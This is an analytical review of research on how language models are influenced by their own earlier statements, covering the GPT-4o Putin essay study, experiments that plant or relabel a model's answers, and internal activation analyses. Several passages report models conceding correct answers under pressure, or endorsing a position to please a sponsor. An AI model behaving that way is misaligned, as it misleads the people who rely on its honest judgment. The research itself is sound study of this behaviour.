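Before their first pilot, the researchers thought choice was unlikely to matter. They expected the essays to affect the rating through what they call a context window effect, in which favourable text in the context makes favourable text more likely to follow. If so, an essay of the same tone and quality should shift the rating equally whether or not GPT-4o had chosen the side.

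Because choice mattered, they concluded that the context window effect could explain only part of the result. They also draw on human psychology, where theories of why people adjust their attitudes to their behaviour all involve a self. In dissonance theory the person asks why "I" did this, and in Bem's self-perception theory the person infers what "I" must think. In their view, an effect that depends on who chose the action implies that someone chose it, "at least as a point of cognitive reference". They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analog of human selfhood. They do not mean that it is conscious or has free will, and they think it most likely mimics human patterns it absorbed from text.

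The human evidence for this argument is weaker than Lehr and colleagues assume, because free choice had no detectable effect in the 2024 replication. GPT-4o therefore matched the textbook account of human behavior, which may be wrong. Eddie Harmon-Jones, a co-author of the GPT-4o study, is one of the psychologists who disputed the replication result.

GPT-4o may have recognized the experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) reran several classic psychology experiments on open models, with and without naming the experiment in the prompt. One tested whether a model would follow a unanimous majority that was plainly wrong about the length of a line. Without the name, gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority, but with it the model did so 83% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either case.

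Bose did not test the essay experiment, and the result can support either side. It shows that a model can produce a famous finding on cue. But the textbook version of the line test produced no conformity when it was unnamed, and Lehr and colleagues never named their experiment either. Any recognition would have to come from the wording alone, though dissonance researchers have used much the same free-choice instruction for decades, so it was at least recognizable.

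### What else differed between the prompts

The context window account predicts no effect of choice only if the essay is the sole relevant text in the context. But the context also contains the instructions, which differed between conditions in more than whether they offered a choice.

In the free-choice version, GPT-4o read that it could choose which side to argue, that the researchers had too few essays on one side, and that it should make the case for Putin being "either a good or a bad leader". In the ordered version, it read that it "must" write a favourable essay, that the essay should argue that he is a good leader, and finally, "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The second prompt is more forceful, asks for one side three times, and gives no reason for wanting it. Any of these differences might affect how GPT-4o treats the essay when it later has to set that essay aside.

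One of the twelve pilot studies gives a rough idea of how much the wording matters. It included a third version, in which the researchers told GPT-4o that it had been randomly assigned a side. This gives the model no more choice than an order does, but without insisting. Each group had about 20 conversations.

| Instruction in the pilot | Score after favourable essay | Score after critical essay | Gap |
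|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered to take a side | 0.44 | -0.81 | 1.25 |
| Randomly assigned a side | 0.73 | -0.91 | 1.64 |
| Free to choose | 1.42 | -0.73 | 2.15 |

Replacing the order with random assignment produced about two-fifths of the increase that Lehr and colleagues would otherwise have credited to choice. They suggest that an order makes the lack of choice more obvious. A simpler explanation is that tone also matters. Tone does not seem to explain the whole increase, because the difference between random assignment and free choice remained statistically significant, but the samples are too small to determine how much it explains.

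In the pilots, the effect of choice depended on how the researchers asked for the rating. The effect appeared in the first two pilots but was not clear in the next two. Lehr and colleagues then added a question that made GPT-4o acknowledge whether it had a choice, and later tried the instruction to disregard the essay and give "true perceptions". With 20 conversations per group, choice had a clear effect with that instruction and no statistically significant effect without it. The main study used the instruction. It was planned in advance and used fresh conversations, so a chance result is unlikely, but the researchers had chosen a wording that had already produced the effect.

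They had a reason for the instruction. GPT-4o might infer that someone who demands a favourable essay likes Putin, and flatter that person by rating Putin more favourably. Such flattery would be stronger after an order and could hide the effect of choice. Their argument is sound on this point, because flattery would make orders raise the ratings more than choice does, and the study found the reverse.

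But another possible explanation is that the instruction to ignore "the prior task" works better on ordered essays, which are obviously exercises, than on freely chosen ones, which look more like their author's opinion. In the pilots, adding the instruction reduced d for the gap between favourable and critical essays from 5.2 to 2.3 when GPT-4o wrote to order, and from 6.6 to 4.0 when it could choose. The groups were small, and part of the fall came from more scattered answers, but the pattern is consistent with ordered essays being easier to discount.

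Text prediction alone could produce this difference. In ordinary writing, people who choose a side usually believe in it, while people who are assigned one may not. A model that has learned this pattern would predict a more favourable rating from someone who chose to write a favourable essay than from someone who was told to. Bem's observers reasoned in much the same way when they guessed the ratings of students they didn't know in the $1 and $20 experiment.

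Lehr and colleagues could reply that inferring one's own attitude from one's own choices is what they mean by a functional analog of selfhood. The disagreement would then be mostly about the word "selfhood". An experiment could make it a factual question again. Researchers would give the model an essay by someone else, tell it that the writer had either chosen the side or been assigned it, and ask the model for its own rating of the subject. If that description had the same effect as it does for the model's own essay, the effect would not depend on a self.

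### Were the freely chosen essays more persuasive?

GPT-4o might also have written better essays when it could choose, and better essays might have influenced the ratings more. To check this, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on how highly the writer seemed to think of him, how positive and how clear the essay was, and how satisfying someone who shared its view would find it. The last question replaced one about persuasiveness because Claude had consistently refused to call favourable essays persuasive in a trial run.

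The freely chosen favourable essays were a little more positive than the ordered ones (6.41 against 6.28 on a seven-point scale), and the freely chosen critical essays were a little less negative. When the researchers adjusted for all four ratings, the extra gap that came with choice shrank only from 0.56 to 0.53.

This makes a large difference in quality unlikely, but the measures were coarse. Average clarity was between 6.87 and 6.97 out of 7 in every group, which left little variation to adjust for. An essay's positivity score also doesn't show which facts or concessions the essay contains, and those stay in the context and could affect the later rating. Pasting the same essays under both sets of instructions would have been a better control, since any remaining difference would have to come from the instructions.

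### A letter and a reply

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the study, also printed a critical letter, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. In it, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected that the context window is "a fact, not a rival hypothesis". An effect of choice works through the context, as any other effect does, and models often react strongly to small changes in a prompt. An unexplained reaction to one such change is therefore poor evidence of a self.

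They also repeated the first study on the website, through OpenAI's API, and with the whole exchange pasted into a single message. In each version, either GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied it. The ratings moved towards the essay in every case, including when the user supplied it.

This replicates the basic effect and shows that an essay can change a model's rating even if the model did not write it. It does not test the second study's result, because Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice. They also go too far in suggesting that a model cannot meaningfully tell its own text from the user's. Chat systems mark in the context who wrote each turn, and those marks can matter. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model's bias towards an earlier answer disappeared when it was told that another model had given that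 answer.

In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues rejected the charge of anthropomorphism, pointing out that they had referred to mimicry and explicitly denied that GPT-4o was sentient. They also presented new data that they say invalidate the evidence in Cummins et al.'s letter.

If an agent has endorsed a promotion, it makes little difference whether the endorsement influences it as its own statement or merely as text. Either way, the influence is an effect of the agent's own statement, because the agent wrote the endorsement. The distinction does matter for predicting how strongly the agent's own words influence it compared with everyone else's.

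### From an essay to an accommodating agent

The two studies show that a requested text shifts a later rating in the same conversation, even when the model has instructions to disregard that text. They do not quite isolate the effect of the model's own words, because the control conversations lacked both the essay about Putin and the request for one, and a user's words alone can move the ratings. Lehr and colleagues mention that GPT-4o rates Putin higher after a user merely calls him underrated. Keeping the request and blanking out the essay would separate the two effects.

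The situation was also much milder than the promotion debate. Nobody argued with GPT-4o or held power over it, and it wrote one essay rather than giving way repeatedly. It gave its rating to the same person who had asked for the essay, so the rating was not private. The researchers collected the rating right after the essay and did not ask for another rating later or carry the essay's conclusion into a new conversation.

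GPT-4o is an old model, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the free-choice test on a newer one. The closest study from 2026, *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, is a simulation. It describes actors, run by language models, that each follow the reasoning of a psychological theory such as dissonance or self-perception. The researchers put them through three classic experiments, including Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task. A minimal actor, used for comparison, showed no attitude change in any of them. The set-up differs from a chat about Putin in many ways, but this result is a reason not to assume that every model in every setting will move towards what it has just said.

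## Experiments that plant, relabel or hide a model's earlier answer

In the Putin experiments, either the essay or the request for it could have changed GPT-4o's rating. Researchers can separate the effect of a model's own words from that of the surrounding text by editing the transcript. They can attribute an answer to the model that it never gave, tell it that someone else gave the answer, or hide its actual answer, and then compare its next responses.

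Psychologists do something similar to people in choice-blindness experiments. Someone picks one of two faces, and the experimenter secretly swaps the pictures, then asks the person to explain a choice they did not make. People notice only 13% of these swaps at the time, according to the summary in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). They can also carry the swapped preferences into later choices between faces, and secretly reversing people's answers to political questions has shifted how they intended to vote.

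### An invented answer to a moral dilemma

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas. One was whether a hospital short of beds should first treat a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). Wang and Koch read the probability of each digit directly for seven of the models and estimated it from 20 sampled answers for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dilemmas suit this kind of test because a model can't dismiss a planted position as a factual mistake.

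A new prompt then repeated the dilemma and added one line, such as "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." The number was always a position the model had given some probability, but not the highest. Wang and Koch counted the position as adopted if it was now more probable than the model's original top choice. Without the added line, it would almost by definition have remained less probable. In other versions, the line attributed the same position to the user or to another AI assistant.

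| Model | Adopted when credited to the model itself | To the user | To another AI | Adopted positions kept after a counter-argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 28% |
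| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 47% |

The first three columns of figures differ only in the stated source of the position. GPT-4o adopted a position 74 percentage points more often when the line attributed it to GPT-4o than when the line attributed it to another AI. For GPT-5.4 the difference was 5 points. No model adopted the answer attributed to the user more often than the one attributed to itself. This is evidence against flattery as the main cause, because flattery should favor the user's answer most.

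Wang and Koch describe GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-2.5 as older models and the other five as newer. In a related test that compared the "previous answer" line with other ways of introducing a position, the newer group adopted between 12% and 42% of the positions presented as their own. They link the weaker effect to developers' efforts to train models not to tell users what they want to hear. But age explains the grouping poorly, because the "older" DeepSeek-V3.2 came out about a year after the "newer" Phi-4. Differences between companies' training methods could matter as much.

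A single added line could still change the newer models' answers. When the line read "Consider position 3 on the scale and evaluate it carefully", GPT-5.4 adopted the position 85% of the time and Phi-4 97%, compared with 12% and 18% when the line presented it as a previous answer. The models were asked only to evaluate the position, but their replies had to begin with a digit, so a model that follows instructions closely might have taken 3 to be the answer the user wanted.

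### Did the models believe the line?

A low adoption rate could mean that the newer models give little weight to their own past answers, or that they doubt the answer was theirs. Each of Wang and Koch's prompts was a single message with no earlier reply from the model. A model that noticed this had good reason to ignore the claim that it had given the answer.

Wu tested whether models accept a false claim about their earlier answer when the real one is still in the context. Fifteen models compared pairs of chatbot replies, picked the better one and explained why. Wu then replied as if the model had picked the other one ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the models went along with the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. Models were more likely to accept the claim when their original preference was weak.

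The reasons in the first reply helped some models catch the false claim. Wu repeated the test with a first reply that contained only the letter of the chosen response. Four models then accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false claim, and one model did better without the reasons.

These results suggest that a planted answer works best when the context has no real answer to contradict it. The newer models' low rates in the dilemma study are therefore hard to apply to an agent that has publicly endorsed a promotion, because that agent would find its real endorsement in the record.

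### The effect of the word "your"

The line about a previous answer says "your" and opens with the instruction "Note that", while the neutral version reads "An earlier response to this question was", followed by the number. To find out which difference matters, Wang and Koch tried all four combinations on 20 of the dilemmas with four models.

| Model | "Note that" and "your" | "Your" only | "Note that" only | Neither |
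|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 24% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 33% | 36% | not given | 10% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini responded much the same way to all four wordings. When Wang and Koch pooled the results from the four models, they found that adoption fell significantly without "your" but not without "Note that", and they conclude that the possessive is responsible for the effect.

That describes Qwen-3.7-Max fairly well, but the effect in GPT-4o depended on both parts, since its rate fell from 81% to 24% when only "your" remained. The pooled test probably didn't detect this because the 81% comes from only 31 trials. The other two models showed almost no effect. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, adopted 19% of the positions described as its own and 23% of those described neutrally.

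### Why the kind of introduction stopped mattering

Wang and Koch then gave each model an argument for its original view on every position it had adopted. Seven of the models still favoured the planted position in 26% to 47% of cases, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%.

GPT-4o adopted far more positions when the line credited them to GPT-4o itself than when it credited them to the user or another AI. However, it kept about 24% of the adopted positions in each case, with no detectable difference. Wang and Koch infer that adopting a position and keeping it are separate processes. They also write that a model defends a planted position "simply because it committed to it a round earlier".

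The design doesn't support this last claim. Each follow-up was an independent call containing the dilemma, a line restating the planted position, and the counter-argument. It left out the reply in which the model had adopted the position and given reasons for it, so the model had no commitment in its context to defend.

This may also explain why the introduction made no difference. According to the appendix, the follow-up prompt was identical across conditions. If so, a position first credited to another AI later appeared as the model's own, and the rates match because the model read the same text each time. According to the main text, however, each follow-up repeated its original line, which would mean that the label loses its influence once the model reads a good argument against the position. On either reading, the figures measure how often the model keeps a planted position when the same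 prompt contains an argument against it. Testing whether an agent sticks to its own concession would require leaving the concession, and the reasons it gave, in the conversation.

### Showing or hiding a real first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues used answers that models had actually given. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Gemma first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt repeated the question and either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

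The second prompt also reported advice from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy.

On average across all of these conditions, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the advice was blank. Three other models also changed their answers less often when their first answers were visible. The table gives the rates after opposing advice.

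| Model | Changed its answer: first answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Seeing its first answer did little to stop GPT-4o from changing it when an adviser disagreed. When the advice was blank, however, it changed its answer 35.2% of the time with the first answer hidden and only 0.7% of the time with it visible.

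Seeing its first answer also made Gemma 3 12B about 21 percentage points more confident in it. This increase was unjustified because the earlier answer came from the same weights and the same question, so it contained no new information. Gemma's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly when its answer was hidden and the advice was blank, but it was overconfident by 21 points when the answer was visible.

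This experiment comes closer than any other so far to the comparison that isolates the own-words term, because the two prompts differ in little except whether they show the model's own answer. However, the prompt that hid the answer also told the model that its answer had been replaced, which might have affected its confidence. Gemma's confidence was accurate in that condition, which suggests that it wasn't affected, but GPT-4o was underconfident by 15 points, so part of its gap may come from the hiding.

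Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the bias. One was that the model copies its previous answer without rereading the question. They asked the model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was evidently rereading the question. Another explanation was that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights, but the bias was just as large for invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt.

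Kumaran and colleagues also told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The bias then disappeared, with the model changing the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that a drive for self-consistency makes the model stick to its own answers.

However, besides attributing the answer to another model, the relabelled prompt included a statement that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such statement about the model's own accuracy. That statement is itself a reason to ignore the answer. Even so, the result agrees with what Wang and Koch found for GPT-4o with different questions and a different way of relabelling.

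A perfectly rational model would show the opposite pattern, because another model's answer is partly independent evidence, while its own earlier answer repeats what it already knows. The exception is an answer reached through long reasoning that the system then drops from later context. That answer may be the only record of work that would take a lot of computation to repeat, so a model trained in such systems would have some reason to trust its earlier answers.

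### How the same bias can protect or entrench

A model's bias towards its own answer helps when that answer was right. It kept Gemma from following bad advice, and in the experiment with three unanimous peers, a small Qwen model gave in far less often when it could see its correct first answer. But the bias favours whichever answer is recorded as the model's own, so an agent that has already conceded is biased towards the concession.

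Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on four-choice trivia questions and estimated that seeing Gemma's first answer added about 1.35 to the log-odds of that answer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent's own statements had this much influence in the promotion debate, and that it would privately say "promote" with a probability of 40% if it could see none of them. That probability would fall to 15% if the agent had spoken against the promotion, and rise to 72% if it had endorsed the promotion to please the sponsor.

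The effect of an endorsement made under pressure could be much smaller than the figure for Gemma, because Gemma's first answers were the ones it had preferred, whereas an accommodating agent has said something it thought less likely. The test with even numbers shows that a model usually discards a plainly wrong answer, even when the record attributes that answer to the model. A decision about a promotion is harder to check, so a model could be less likely to discard a concession it made there.

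When Gemma's answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, given the adviser's stated accuracy. Supporting advice had close to the correct effect. An agent could therefore give way too easily to an objection and then hold too firmly to the answer it gave in response. Kumaran and colleagues measured both biases, but only within single exchanges. They did not leave a changed answer in the record and then question the model again without the adviser.

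The size of a concession may also matter. In Wang and Koch's dilemma study, five of the eight models were less likely to adopt a planted position the further it was from their own. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, each extra step on the seven-point scale roughly halved the odds of adopting it. So several small concessions, each close to the agent's current position, could move it further than one large one. The study did not test this, because each prompt planted only one position.

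### What text does when nobody has said it

Hu and Qu found that six unattributed lines overturned about two-thirds of the correct answers given by the models they tested. An endorsement in the transcript could therefore affect an agent's later answers even if the model ignored who wrote it.

Hu and Qu tested whether the six lines had to name a real option to change the models' answers. When the lines named an option that did not exist, such as "E" in a question with four choices, harmful changes fell to 15.2%. Rewording each line differently left the rate at 65.9%, so the lines did not have to be identical. Repeating the correct answer corrected 63.1% of the models' initial errors.

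Naming a speaker did not reliably strengthen the effect. On two of the models, a single line without a speaker overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while the same claim from one named person overturned 51.3%. Whether the text looked like evidence mattered more. In another test on those two models, unlabeled wrong answers overturned 97.0% of correct answers, while wrong answers described as an unrelated random string overturned 52.0%.

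When an experiment plants an answer, part of the effect may therefore come from the planted words themselves, and only the rest from the model taking them for its own. Comparing responses to two of the lines used in the dilemma study roughly separates these effects. GPT-4o moved to the planted position 11% of the time after the neutral line and 81% of the time after the line that called the position its own, so most of the effect depended on ownership. GPT-5.4-mini showed no sign of an ownership effect.

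The models in Hu and Qu's study were small (at most 9 billion parameters) and read six lines instead of one, so the study's 66.5% can't simply be subtracted from figures for other models. It does suggest that bare text can have a large effect.

Labelling an answer by group, without attributing it to the model itself, has a modest effect. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) had 12 open models answer questions after seven other participants had all given the same wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no group label, 16.7% when they were labelled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. Some of the groups were arbitrary, such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green".

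Asking the models to reason first halved the rate without labels, to 6.7%, and removed most of the differences between groups. Most models in the planting experiments, by contrast, answered at once, and Wang and Koch required the digit to come before the justification. An agent that reasons first might be less influenced by its earlier answers, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's o1-preview reasons before answering, yet it changed its answer much less often when it could see its first answer (18.1%) than when it could not (42.6%).

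### From a planted sentence to a real concession

Strictly speaking, a model can't treat text it produced differently from identical text that a researcher inserted. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number and the model says 7.

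Suppose the game runs many times, and the model always picks its most probable word until the final question. Every run then reaches that question with the same text and the same internal state. If some runs end in 7 and others in 4, the model can't have settled on the number before that question. Only text carries over between turns, so an exact copy of a real endorsement, in the same place in the same transcript, would have the same effect as the original.

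However, the planted answers were nothing like word-for-word copies. Wang and Koch's was a single digit, presented in the user's message as a claim about the past. A real endorsement appears in the agent's own turn and usually gives reasons, which could persuade the agent again when it rereads them and so make the endorsement more influential than a planted digit. But the agent can also see the sponsor's demand just above its endorsement, which gives it grounds to discount what it said, as Bem's observers discounted praise that someone was paid $20 to give.

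Researchers can make a planted statement more realistic by writing it into the model's own turn, a technique called prefilling, but the model may recognize from the style that it didn't write the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models that have been through the later stages of training recognize their own output and react to it. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was told that someone else might have written the start of its reply and asked to look for phrases it would not naturally choose. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight models by asking each, after a conversation, whether anyone had tampered with its earlier turns. If a model can tell inserted text from its own, experiments with inserted text may underestimate the effect of its real statements.

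It is safer to start from statements the model really made. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using ordinary conversations between users and chatbots. When they shortened each past reply to one sentence, or kept only the latest exchange, the quality of the next reply often stayed the same. But they also found that models carried errors and invented facts from their own earlier replies into later ones. These conversations involved no social pressure, and the researchers measured the quality of the replies, not the model's stance.

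Wu applied pressure in another part of the study. The user correctly stated which reply the model had preferred, said the other one was much better and asked it to reconsider. The median model gave way in 91.4% of cases, although most of the same models had firmly corrected a false account of their choice. These were real concessions, made with the model's original choice and reasons still in view. Wu didn't ask a later question to test whether the concession had changed the model's preference.

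No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of a concession that an agent really made by both hiding it and relabeling it. To do so, researchers would let the agent give way under pressure, then compare its private answers when the concession is kept, when it is blanked out, and when the same words are credited to a different participant. If relabeling made no difference, any effect would come from what the words say. If relabeling weakened the effect, part of the effect would depend on the agent treating the words as its own.

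## Measurements inside the model

A private answer is still text the model writes, but researchers can also examine the computation that produces it. A model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through dozens of layers that each update it. The final activations at the last token determine which token is likely to come next.

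With access to a model's weights, researchers can record these numbers and change them while the model runs. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude had to complete a sentence about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it answered 8. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but a pattern linked to it appeared in the activations partway through. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. This edit showed that the answer depended on the pattern, which recording alone could not show.

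Measurements inside the model can trace how an agent's own words affect its later answers. They can also show whether an agent that gives way in public still computes its original answer internally.

### How one answer affects a different question

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested 22 open models with 0.5 billion to 73 billion weights, using six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. The questions about chess included whether it is a sport, whether it is dangerous and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong paired each question with every other question about the same subject, in both orders, for a total of 3,600 pairs.

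The prompt asked the model to respond as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. Armstrong put either "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn as its answer to the first question, asked the second question, and compared the results:

coupling = log-odds of Yes after answering "Yes" − log-odds of Yes after answering "No"

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of Yes on the second question are 1.0 after a Yes on the first and 0.2 after a No. The coupling is the difference, 0.8, and the probability of a second Yes is 73% after a Yes and 55% after a No. A negative coupling would mean that a Yes on the first question made a Yes on the second less likely than a No would.

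Changing the model's first answer moved the probability of Yes on the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. The model's own answer must cause this difference, because the two conversations differ only in that one token and nobody applies pressure in either. However, the comparison is between two opposite answers, not between an answer and no answer.

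To find how the first answer has this effect, Armstrong subtracted the activations at the token "No" from those at the token "Yes":

direction for a question = activations at "Yes" − activations at "No"

The result is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list of numbers, which researchers call a direction. Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have higher coupling. The correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models on subjects that Armstrong had set aside for testing.

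Averaging the directions over many questions gives one shared direction for each model. Armstrong then removed the information it carried, an edit known as ablation:

new activations = activations − (amount along the direction − average amount) × direction

If the amount along the direction is 5 after a Yes and 1 after a No, and the average in ordinary text is 2, the edit sets both to 2. Later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish a Yes from a No. Applied across a band of layers, the edit left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. In the 19 models trained as assistants, removing a random direction left between 75% and 106% of the coupling.

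This is strong evidence that the effect of a one-word answer depends on a simple internal trace. Armstrong calls this trace the "commitment direction", but it is less clear that it represents a commitment. The edit also changed some answers to questions where the models had no earlier answer to be consistent with. Qwen3-1.7B reversed 40% of those answers even with a milder edit that left the first token alone. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. All the first answers were in the model's own turn, so the experiment does not show whether another speaker's "Yes" would leave the same trace.

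In 18 of the 19 assistant models, the milder edit worsened the prediction of ordinary text by at most 1.3% on a standard measure. Someone running an open model could therefore suppress much of this influence, but Armstrong advises testing the edit on the task in question before using it. An agent that must stay consistent across turns may need the information the edit removes.

### When an answer pushes the next one away

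Answering the first question often made a model less likely to give the same answer to the second. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Yes to the first question raised the chance of a Yes to the second in only 19% of question pairs.

Some negative couplings make sense. For example, a respondent who has just called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to also call it a vegetable. But results differed widely between models that were asked the same questions, so the meaning of the questions only partly explains the couplings.

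Armstrong also added a fixed amount of the shared direction to the activations and recorded which way the second answer moved. This was possible in 20 of the models. Three of those were base models, which are trained only to continue text. The table compares the base models with versions that were trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Pairs where a Yes made a later Yes more likely | Questions that moved away from Yes when Armstrong added the direction |
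|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B, later instruction-tuned release | 12% | 96% |

In all three model families, instruction tuning made the answers to more questions shift in the opposite direction. Three families are too few to establish a general rule, and Armstrong does not identify what in the training causes the change.

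The effect also depended on the prompt. In the later Qwen3-4B release, an earlier Yes made a later Yes more likely in 12% of pairs when the model was posing as a survey respondent, and in 81% when the prompt called it a helpful assistant. The weights, questions and planted answers were the same in both cases. A trace of the earlier answer was present under both prompts, but the model responded to it differently.

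An agent's endorsement of a promotion could therefore shift its answers to related questions, such as whether the candidate is ready to lead a team, in either direction. This is consistent with the experiments in which seeing an earlier answer made a model more likely to repeat it, because those experiments asked the same question again. Armstrong's models also gave one-word answers without reasoning first, and writing a paragraph of argument may affect a model differently from answering "Yes".

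### Does a model accept planted words as its own?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested how a model distinguishes planted words from words it meant to say. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to name the word that came to mind. Lindsey forced its reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model usually called the word an accident.

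Lindsey then repeated the test while adding the pattern for "bread" to the activations on the original sentence, before the forced reply. The model called the word accidental less often. In one example, it made up a reason why the sentence had made it think of bread, then backed away from the reason because it was so odd. Lindsey also added the pattern for an unrelated word, to control for the effect of disturbing the activations at all. Adding the matching pattern only after the forced word, while the model read the question about it, did not have a similar effect.

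These results suggest that the model judges whether it meant a word partly by comparing the word with earlier activations that carry a prediction of what it would say. The test covered 50 sentence-word pairs. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, weaker in other Claude models, and depended on which layer received the pattern.

A concession that an agent really makes under pressure should usually pass such a check. The sponsor's demand is in the context, so the activations just before the endorsement already point towards endorsing. An endorsement planted where nothing earlier prompts it should fail more often. This is an inference from a test in which Lindsey planted single words, not opinions or arguments.

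A model can also accept words as its own without following them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, the researchers asked models for harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then planted a reply in favour of the other option and asked for a final answer. In 28% of these conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but afterwards identified the planted reply as its own. Rewriting planted text in another model's style made Claude models better at spotting it, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. That depended on whether the text went against the model's usual preference.

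### What agents still work out after giving in

Armstrong and Lindsey forced a model's answer without any social pressure. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou looked inside agents that gave way to a majority. They used facts that take two steps to work out. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify Spain and then Madrid. Ni and Zou call the intermediate fact, here Spain, the bridge.

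The agent first answered correctly on its own. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, which was correct for a different question. Nobody mentioned Spain or Italy. A moderator asked the agent to answer again, and Ni and Zou recorded the activations at the point where its new answer would begin.

They read the activations with the Jacobian lens, the method behind the spider example. Anthropic explains that, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word at some later point. When applied to activations, the lens ranks the words. The bridge score is how often the bridge was among the top 100 words, minus how often an unrelated country, city or university was. A score of 0 means both appeared there equally often. The vocabularies have between 128,000 and 262,000 entries, so a word is unlikely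 to reach the top 100 by chance.

| Model | Gave in | Bridge score in agents that gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 |

In three of the four models, agents often still represented the fact behind their original answer when they were about to give the majority's answer. Ni and Zou call these agents silent dissenters. Qwen3.5-4B's high score comes from only 54 agents, because so few gave in. On the same questions, the score was also lower in every model when agents gave in than when their peers agreed with them. It fell by about a tenth in Qwen3.5-4B, half in Qwen3.6-27B and nearly three-quarters in Gemma, and it fell almost to zero in Llama.

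The scores depend on the cut-off. With only the top 10 words, the score was 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and zero in the other models. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without a cut-off, all four models, including Llama, ranked the bridge above the unrelated entity. Llama's near-zero score therefore does not mean that no trace remained.

The researchers fixed their hypotheses, layers and question types for each model before running its main tests. They had first tried a more direct method, looking in the activations for the agent's original answer to a multiple-choice question. To check this method, they had a coordinator tell agents which letter to report, regardless of what the agents thought. The researchers knew that the agent's own letter differed from the reported one, but it ranked first in the activations in none of 1,000 cases. Because the method failed to detect a known disagreement, they switched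 to reading the bridge.

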